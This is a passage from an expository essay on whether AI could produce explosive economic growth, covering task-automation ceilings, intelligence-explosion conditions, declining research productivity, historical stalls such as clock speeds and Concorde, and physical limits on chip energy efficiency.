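Jones and his fellow economist Christopher Tonetti gave an extreme example of this in a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer if everything else stayed the same.

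That result follows if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. In that case, an unlimited supply of inputs that earn a share *s* of income multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). A 2 per cent share gives a 2 per cent gain, a 50 per cent share doubles output, and a 90 per cent share raises it tenfold. Even with weak links, then, a broad breakthrough can raise output a great deal, though a narrow one adds little.

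The past looks consistent with this. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that about 87 per cent of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had kept improving their machines but had never given them new tasks. The tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from better machines, and most of the growth came from automating those tasks. The estimate relies on using ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

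Jones warns that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, they may bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one link can do great damage to everything that depends on it. Obstacles to growth therefore may not prevent a catastrophe. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might barely raise economic growth but could help someone hack the financial system.

### How high is the ceiling?

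Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research itself. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and *L* human researchers do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed:

*L* ÷ (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is close to zero, the ceiling is ten times the original human capacity, because all the humans move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the original capacity, because the abundance of automated work partly makes up for the scarcity of human work.

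| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The objection that humans will always be needed for something is therefore weak unless someone specifies how much they will be needed. If people remain essential for 1 per cent of research tasks, the ceiling is somewhere between a hundredfold and a millionfold increase, depending on σ, and even a hundredfold increase would transform a field.

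With limited computing power, capacity is often well below the ceiling. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 has a ceiling of 100,000. If its chips can do the work of 9,000 researchers, its capacity is 10,000. If they can do the work of 99,000, its capacity is 55,000. Another tenfold increase in the AI workforce raises capacity only to about 92,500, because by then the human tasks are almost the only constraint.

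Tadepalli then asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, a scenario called a software-driven intelligence explosion. He finds that this requires two kinds of progress, and that very fast progress of one kind can't compensate for slow progress of the other. AI has to need less computing power to run, because otherwise the chips support a fixed number of AI researchers, and automating more tasks only spreads them more thinly. AI also has to take over more tasks, or the tasks left to humans will stop the acceleration.

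The two conditions are that the AI workforce the chips can run and the ceiling must each more than double every time cumulative research effort doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling doubles when the human share of tasks falls by 29 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to 7.1. If σ is near zero, the human share has to halve for the ceiling to double. Tadepalli's simulations, with inputs spread across the published evidence, meet both conditions about half the time.

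He acknowledges the model's omissions. Its only computing power runs AI researchers, so it can't include a shortage of chips for experiments, which may be one of the biggest obstructions. Leaving that out could make the model overstate progress. It could also understate progress, because it counts an AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue only as a more efficient worker, and never allows AI to take over the last of the tasks. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

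### Land, investment and law

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. They think most are weak because nobody has quantified them.

Part of their own case is that an economy can build AI workers much faster than it can raise people. In one of their models, technology never improves, but growth still passes 30 per cent a year if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>, where *s* is the share of income that people save. They put the cost at about $15,000, so it would be enough to save 20 per cent of income, a rate Western countries have reached.

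The $15,000 is based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, and it doesn't include robots. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite an estimate ten times higher, which would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000 and require people to save their entire income. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at the prices of the time. But they also note that the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years. If prices keep falling at that rate, the tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years, so the higher estimate would delay explosive growth rather than rule it out.

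**Fixed inputs.** The supply of land is fixed and energy is limited, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that these limits are far away. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. At 30 per cent a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years. On this reckoning, land and energy would eventually limit growth, but could still allow a decade or two of very fast growth first.

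Inputs can also limit growth before they run out. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can explode if a 1 per cent increase in everything that investment can expand, such as AI workers, machines and buildings, raises output by at least 0.68 per cent. Better technology supplies the other 0.32, according to US productivity data. They think the true figure is well above 0.68 today, but acknowledge that it could fall if land or energy became scarce.

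Erdil and Besiroglu also try to allow for a bottleneck that nobody has identified. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck over that period, the slow growth of population. A standard rule for estimating chances from few cases gives a 40 per cent probability that another will appear before growth speeds up a further tenfold. This base rate rests on a single bottleneck, and they lower it substantially after looking at specific candidates.

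**Slow investment.** Factories and power stations take time to build. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years reduce the growth rate only slightly. They point out that China kept up growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached about 15. Growth of 30 per cent would be twice that peak, and they add that AI could help with the building. Such growth is possible, but China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and the help from AI is part of what they are trying to establish.

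Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the use of data, or require human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms. In a task model, a supervision rule caps α. If the law reserved 10 per cent of tasks for people and σ were 0.5, output could still rise a hundredfold. To block explosive growth, the rules would have to cover a lot of work, last for decades and hold almost everywhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to block it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country. They expect AI rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it.

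**Slow automation.** If the hardest tasks need vastly more computing power than the easiest, automation could take so long that growth never looks explosive. For example, a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years is only about 12 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, and that most of the gains would come at the end.

The ceiling formula illustrates how late they could come. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks every year, do them in unlimited amounts, and σ is 0.5. Output rises fourfold in the first 50 years, or less than 3 per cent a year. Near the end, it rises fourfold in the single year when the human share of tasks falls from 2 per cent to 1. We should therefore expect a long period of modest growth whether or not an explosion is coming.

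Several of the other objections also depend on σ. For example, if AI systems are too unreliable to work unsupervised, people might have to keep doing a quarter of all tasks. At σ = 1/3, that would limit the gain to eightfold, which Erdil and Besiroglu agree could prevent explosive growth. They warn against treating such objections as independent, because a lower σ would strengthen all of them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

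### Physical work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics or logic. Machines may therefore learn to reason long before they can do a plumber's job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this idea to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which enough computing power can eventually replace any worker.

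In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of mental work, and computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years but need 92 years to do the physical work. If computing power doubled every year instead, this 80-year gap would shrink to about 23 years.

Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing power can automate. These would be a permanent bottleneck, but they wouldn't stop growth in his example, because he sets σ at 1. Output would keep growing at roughly 10 per cent a year, about half as fast as computing power, and workers would keep half of all income. With σ below 1, the same tasks would eventually cap output. So even if robots can never fix pipes, the effect on growth depends on how well more of other goods and services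 could make up for a shortage of plumbing.

### Feedback between fields

Slow progress in one field can matter less if advances in another field speed it up. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study this in a 2026 paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* According to Tadepalli, they treat AI as one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop, with advances in some sectors spilling over into others.

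As an invented example, suppose AI researchers work on both software and chips, and *r* is 0.6 in each. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by the amount of computing power. When research effort doubles, software and chips each contribute 0.6 of a doubling, so the AI workforce grows by 1.2 doublings, which is more than enough to keep progress accelerating.

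Showing that *r* is below 1 for software rules out an explosion from software alone, but may leave open a wider one that includes hardware. The wider loop is slower, though, because new software can be running within hours, while better chips need new designs, machines and factories. If each cycle takes years, even favourable total returns may not produce fast progress for a long time.

### Time as a bottleneck

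Most of these models treat feedback as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to produce the next. Ord examines what happens when each trip around the feedback loop instead takes a certain amount of time, which he calls the generation time. For AI, this might be the time needed to design and train a model that can then help design its successor.

In the continuous version of Jones's equation, AI progress that accelerates always reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord proves that when progress comes in separate generations, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Halving it every time is fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's naive calculation for engineers who run on their own chips, and progress then reaches infinity even if each generation adds only the same small amount. If generations instead take a year,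 half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time passes four years by the 31st generation and grows without limit, so no improvement per generation, however large, can reach infinity by a fixed date.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but those are a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the light-based machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

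This is a strong objection to any forecast that goes to infinity, but a much weaker one to forecasts of rapid progress. Suppose performance doubles every generation, and generations take two years, then one year, then six months, then three months, which is the minimum. Performance rises sixteenfold in the first three years and nine months, and sixteenfold every year after that.

Ord's own scenario has this shape. Progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and levels off when the systems approach some other limit. He lists several possible limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, and intelligence itself. A minimum generation time limits the speed of progress but does not determine how far it can go.

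Adding researchers can speed up a slow generation, but Jones's λ limits how much. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because many of them try the same things or wait for each other's results. By contrast, if every researcher, experiment and training run were a hundred times faster, progress would be a hundred times faster. A million copies of an AI working in parallel may therefore achieve much less than one team that could do everything a million times faster.

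### One model, two futures

Jones and Tonetti ran their model of the US economy with two sets of numbers. When they assumed that AI would continue the pattern of past automation across the private business sector, growth rose to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy would start to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, incomes became infinite in around 2060. Both runs include weak links and the same feedback between automation and ideas, so the results differ because of the numbers chosen, and those have to be measured.

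Their results are also still changing. These figures come from a late March 2026 draft, which includes a warning that the numbers may change. Less than three weeks earlier, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited the paper as projecting output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks so seriously.

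Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets Jones's essay as a reason to expect only modest effects on growth in the medium term. That interpretation is fair, but a decade of modest effects would provide little evidence about which of the two futures is coming, because weak links limit growth at first in both.

Ord concludes that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, Jones's equation would suggest that it was heading for infinity, but Ord shows that other equations fit the same figures and never reach it. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times. It would also be worth reporting the share of research tasks that still need a person, since two laboratories with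 the same growth today could have very different ceilings.

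## The historical record of slowing research and stalled technologies

Jones and Tonetti got two very different futures from one model by changing its numbers, and the past is the obvious source of better ones. Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep various fields advancing. Historians have described technologies that stalled, which show how obstructions work in practice and whether people got around them.

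### Research productivity

Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold rise in the research needed for each doubling, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity, such as crop yield, divided by the number of researchers trying to raise it. If this ratio is constant, a team of fixed size can sustain the same percentage growth indefinitely.

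The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, not a headcount, so it also includes money spent on equipment. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and it still has 1,000 if it spends $80 million when they earn $80,000.

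The table gives results from an earlier version, the working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The last column converts their estimates into *r*, the returns to research effort.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Time to halve | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 years | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 years | 5 |
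| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 years | 0.14 |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 11 years | 0.15 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | 20 years | – |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | 10 years | – |

The size of the decline depends on what counts as research. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how the industry's spending is added up. For cotton, research productivity rose slightly if research on pests and weeds is included. The decline isn't always steady. The years of life saved per cancer trial rose for the ten years before 1985, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Drug research became 11 times less productive by 2007 and then partly recovered. Still, research productivity fell in more than 85 per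 cent of the firms that Bloom and colleagues examined, and Clancy reports similar results for firms in China and Germany.

Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their *r* of 5 is far above the threshold of 1 at which automated research would accelerate. This *r* is the number of times transistor counts doubled (about 21) divided by the number of times research effort doubled (about four). Research productivity fell so fast because demand for better chips led firms to expand research very quickly. The estimate of 5 may be too high because it credits chip research with useful discoveries from other fields, such as materials science. Doubling the transistors also doesn't double a chip's usefulness.

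Research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years. A hundredfold increase in the research workforce is 6.64 doublings, so it would offset about 86 years of decline. If the workforce grew gradually, by about 5.5 per cent a year, technology could keep advancing at today's rate for those 86 years.

If all the extra researchers arrived at once and their number then stayed fixed, progress would be much faster at first. Ideas would also become harder to find much sooner, because the difficulty depends on how much progress has been made, not on how much time has passed. If productivity across the economy now grows by 1.5 per cent a year, Jones's equation implies that the 86 years of progress would take about 19, with most of it in the first five. Duplicated work and weak links would make it take longer. This is a large acceleration but well short of a century of progress in a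 decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated would require a 600-fold increase in research effort.

### What has become harder

Some critics reject measuring progress in percentages. Clancy points out that US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, which was 1.5 per cent of the yield at the start and 1 per cent at the end. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had become harder to find, while their critics would say that steady effort had brought steady progress. Neither description implies a ceiling, since yields were still rising.

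Other critics object to tracking single technologies, because people replace them, as they replaced horses with cars. This is less of a problem for the medical figures, which count years of life saved by any treatment, old or new, and for figures covering the whole economy. But productivity growth can also slow for reasons that have little to do with ideas, such as consumers spending more on services or fewer workers moving to where the jobs are.

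In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how research leads to ideas from how ideas lead to growth. They tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research were rising. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their productivity faster, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

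Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a firm can file several narrow ones for a single invention. If patents have become narrower, ideas could be getting scarcer while patents per dollar rise. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence against this narrowing, but it doesn't rule out that all firms' patents have narrowed at the same pace.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstruction lies outside research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, suggests that ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, that slower growth in the labour supply may mean fewer new companies, and that large firms may use political connections to hold back competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. Such obstacles would delay the benefits of AI research more than the research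 itself. Like Jones's weak links, they might do little to delay the dangers.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Counting patents or papers doesn't measure their importance. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that both papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive over several decades. They scored each one using the CD index, which is based on what later authors cite.

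Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, the works in its reference list, or both. Six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the earlier works. The score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it and none of them cite the works in its reference list.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that papers with no references explain most of the decline in measured disruptiveness. A single citation gives such a paper the maximum score of 1, because it has no references that the citing paper could also cite. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers with that score from the published chart, although they were still in the analysis. When records like these were removed from the analysis, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller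 for patents.

Holst and colleagues then checked samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents actually cited earlier work. They concluded that the curve falls mainly because databases recorded references more completely over time.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when they exclude every work without references. Using the critics' preferred dataset and measure, they found that average disruptiveness fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' regression, which adjusts for missing references, to the original data on papers, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, a little less than the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

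Park, Leahey and Funk also criticised the data that Holst and colleagues had used for papers, which came largely from an open database called SciSciNet. They matched its entries to other databases and found that 20 per cent of the matched sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The hand check is therefore weak evidence against the original result for papers. It is stronger evidence for patents, because both sides used the same patent database.

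Removing every paper with a score of 1 also removes any real breakthroughs among them, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, which has no references. The regression is a fairer test, and it supports a real decline, though missing references probably exaggerated the decline in the original analysis.

Park and colleagues list nearly 100 later studies that found declining disruptiveness, including an analysis of 114 million papers across three databases. Their list isn't a neutral review, because they are on one side of the dispute. But they also cite studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-moving fields, including AI, and that rise is hard to explain if the whole decline comes from better record-keeping.

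A decline in the average disruptiveness of papers, even if real, needn't mean fewer breakthroughs. "Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. That fits the other evidence that each breakthrough now takes more research.

Clancy describes another sign of slowing, which is that Nobel Prizes in science now go more often to older discoveries. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 per cent went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50 per cent. Recent discoveries may be less impressive, or more discoveries may deserve a prize than the committees can reward, so the winners wait longer.

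### Stagnation and the longer record

Two economists used such evidence in broader accounts of stagnation. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen argued that the United States had used up its easy sources of growth, such as settling free land, educating bright children who would once have had little schooling, and making the simpler inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argued that the great inventions of the century after 1870, including electric light, the car and indoor plumbing, could happen only once. He thought the faster US productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 was temporary, and that growth would at best return to its slower rate of 1973 to 1996.

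Neither Cowen nor Gordon claimed that progress had stopped. Cowen described a delay, writing in his subtitle that America will "(Eventually) Feel Better". Gordon's claim is closer to a lasting slowdown, and it can be tested. He would be wrong if US productivity grew much faster than its 1973–96 rate for a decade or more.

Growth rates have changed much more over the longer record. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.01 per cent a year in the first thousand years AD, 0.2 per cent a year between 1000 and 1820, and 2.2 per cent a year from 1820 to 1998. At those rates, output doubles in about 7,000 years, 300 years and 32 years. Anyone in 1700 who used the previous few centuries to estimate the maximum rate of growth would have guessed far too low.

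These estimates include population growth, and the early ones are partly guesswork. Erdil and Besiroglu describe growth that sped up until around 1900 but stopped accelerating during the twentieth century. In the theory they favour, Jones's feedback between technology and population weakened as birth rates fell in richer countries. Long-run growth should then be about as fast as population growth, with a maximum of around 3 per cent a year.

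This theory can explain both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown, and it implies that growth could speed up again if AI made it possible to expand the supply of researchers. Other economists give more credit to institutions such as property rights. If they are right, adding researchers might make less difference. The long record is good evidence that growth rates can change by orders of magnitude, but it can't show that another increase is due.

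### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 million cycles a second (66 MHz) in 1993, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in 2004, a doubling about every two years. Another 20 years at that pace would have raised speeds a thousandfold. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 GHz, about 1.6 times the 2004 figure.

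Heat was the obstacle to higher clock speeds. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrank transistors and lowered the voltage in proportion, the chip could run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. By about 2005 this no longer worked, because lowering the voltage much further would have made transistors leak too much current when switched off. Higher clock speeds therefore meant more heat.

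This ceiling was economic. Enthusiasts have run chips at about 9 GHz with extreme cooling, but few people would pay for a computer that needs liquid nitrogen.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on one chip. Intel and AMD both began selling dual-core desktop chips in 2005. Some tasks benefit very little, because each step needs the result of the last. Neural networks benefit enormously, because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and thousands of small processors can share it. The ceiling on clock speeds therefore barely delayed AI. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has nearly 17,000 small processors and runs at about 2 GHz, roughly half the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium.

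### Supersonic passenger flight

The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Airlines had placed options for more than 70, but only the British and French national airlines bought any, and just 14 entered service.

Bloom and colleagues mention aircraft speed as a possible case of steeply diminishing returns to research. But Concorde's engineers succeeded, and the problem was the cost of flying so fast. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven times as much lift as drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747. It therefore needed more than twice as much thrust to keep each tonne in the air, and fuel became much more expensive after 1973. It also carried only about 100 passengers, so fares were very high, and most travellers preferred slower, cheaper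 flights.

Its sonic boom also limited where it could fly. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed the routes across America and left mostly ocean crossings. The smaller market meant that development costs had to be spread over fewer aircraft. Even without the ban, though, a plane this expensive to run would have struggled.

Supersonic passenger service stopped more than two decades ago and has not resumed, though this may prove to be a long delay. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and in June of that year President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Ordinary airliners still cruise at about the speed of the first jets of the late 1950s, which looks like a limit on speed. But flying has become much cheaper and safer since then, and those are improvements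 that most customers would pay for.

### Factory electrification

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity did so little for US productivity until the 1920s. He was responding to a similar puzzle about computers, which had spread through offices in the 1980s with no obvious effect on productivity.

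In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use. Factories often had several storeys, which kept the machines close to the engine. The first owners to switch to electricity usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone, so they gained little.

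The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and managers and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants.

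In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in US factories, and around 1920 their share reached about half. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about 5 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to electric motors.

The delay in using electric power lasted about four decades, though motors and power stations kept improving throughout. A critic of rapid AI progress can reasonably expect a similar delay in the use of AI in offices and hospitals. The comparison is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build the systems can also be their first users and don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out.

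### What people could see in advance

Some of these obstructions were visible beforehand. Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned in 2001 that chips would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor if the trend continued. Intel nevertheless expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 GHz. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for months to see how people would react, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with the booms. Concorde's designers could also calculate its fuel use, although they could hardly have predicted oil prices.

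The delay in electrification was harder to foresee. Engineers understood the advantages of giving each machine its own motor by the early 1900s, but they would also have had to predict how quickly owners would replace old factories. A count of factories by age would have helped them make that prediction.

To judge whether a technology will stall, we can ask which drawback grows fastest as it improves, whether customers want more of the quantity that is improving, whether there is another way to get the same result, and how much existing equipment must wear out before it is replaced. Someone who asked these questions about clock speeds in 2001 could have predicted that they would level off, and might have noticed that parallel computing already existed.

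But warnings are easy to find once we know what happened, and technologies that kept improving drew warnings too. Bloom and colleagues remark that there always seems to be discussion of Moore's law slowing down. If 90 per cent of the technologies that stalled had drawn a serious warning, and 60 per cent of those that didn't stall had too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. A warning would then raise the probability of a stall from 30 per cent to 39 per cent. A warning that gives a mechanism and a date should count for more, but nobody can work out how much more from the famous cases alone.

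These cases are also poor evidence of how often technologies stall. Most projects that fail early leave few records, and historians rarely write about a machine that never left the laboratory. If 40 out of 100 technologies stalled, and histories included 90 per cent of the successes but only a quarter of the failures, they would describe 54 successes and 10 failures, and the failure rate would appear to be 16 per cent instead of 40. Writers who want to warn against optimism have the opposite bias, because they can choose all their examples from the ten failures.

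Measurements of research productivity have a similar problem. Crops and chips have good data over many decades partly because they kept improving and attracting investment. Bloom and colleagues looked at thousands of firms to get a wider sample, but these were listed companies that reported research spending, and the main analysis dropped decades in which a firm shrank. Research productivity still fell sharply when they relaxed that rule.

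A better method is to start with a list made before the results were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel of experts judged fewer than half to have arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. This comes closer to the base rate needed to assess a vague worry about obstruction, and it suggests that the rate differs a great deal between fields. However, the failures include inventions that nobody could build, that came late, or that hardly anyone wanted.

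## Physical limits and the supply of power, chips, data and money

Some of the inventions Kahn and Wiener expected were merely late, while others may be impossible. The laws of physics set limits that no amount of spending can change. A shortage of electricity or chips delays progress for about as long as it takes to build a power station or a factory.

### The least energy a computation can use

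In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always gives off heat. A box holding a single gas molecule can store one bit, with the molecule in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. One way is to let it move through the whole box and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work, and if the temperature stays constant, all of that work leaves the box as heat.

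One molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives:

minimum energy = *kT* ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A colder chip could erase bits with less energy, but pumping the heat out into a warm room would use up the saving, even with a perfect refrigerator. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to the minimum by erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny glass bead in a laser trap.

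Current chips are far from the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which entered full production in 2026. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment's power. At top speed, each chip does 35 million billion 4-bit operations a second (arithmetic on numbers stored in only four bits, which is often precise enough for AI). Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, enough in principle to erase 25 million bits.

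But one operation has to erase more than one bit. If an operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, Rubin uses between 8,000 and 800,000 times the minimum energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a similar range for a single switch, 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. It also says that AI hardware is at least 10<sup>19</sup> times less efficient than physics allows, but that figure appears to compare the energy for a whole token (a word or part of a word) with the minimum for erasing a few bits. Producing a token currently takes about a trillion operations, and nobody knows how few would be enough, so the larger figure is weak evidence of how much chips can improve.

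### Why chips will stop well short of it

A transistor that used only the Landauer minimum, *kT* ln 2, would be useless. Heat makes electrons jitter, and the chance that this jitter flips a switch is roughly e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *E* is the energy holding the switch in place. At the Landauer minimum, that chance is one half. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, each needs about 64 times the Landauer minimum to keep the chip's errors below one a second.

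Charging wires takes much more energy. A chip has to charge a wire to send a signal, and the energy needed is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Charging a typical wire 240 nanometres long to 0.7 volts takes about 8,000 times the minimum. Shorter wires or a lower voltage would reduce this, but the leakage that ended the rise in clock speeds also limits how far the voltage can fall, since even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs 60 thousandths of a volt to change its current tenfold.

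*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) combines these energy requirements to estimate how efficient the present kind of chip can become. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor much closer, at about 100 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per operation, and describes progress as already flattening. But Rubin's 4-bit operations use about 70 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, even including the energy used by the rest of the data centre. A floor is therefore hard to test if it doesn't specify how many bits the numbers have.

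Much of the recent progress has also come from using numbers with fewer bits. On 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin does about 2.7 times as much per joule as the H100, if the H100's share of cooling and other overheads is included. That is roughly a 1.3-fold gain a year, close to the long-run rate of 1.28 in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers has brought much bigger gains, but there isn't much room below 4 bits. At 1.28-fold a year, Rubin's successors would take about 21 years to reach the 16-bit version of the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated.

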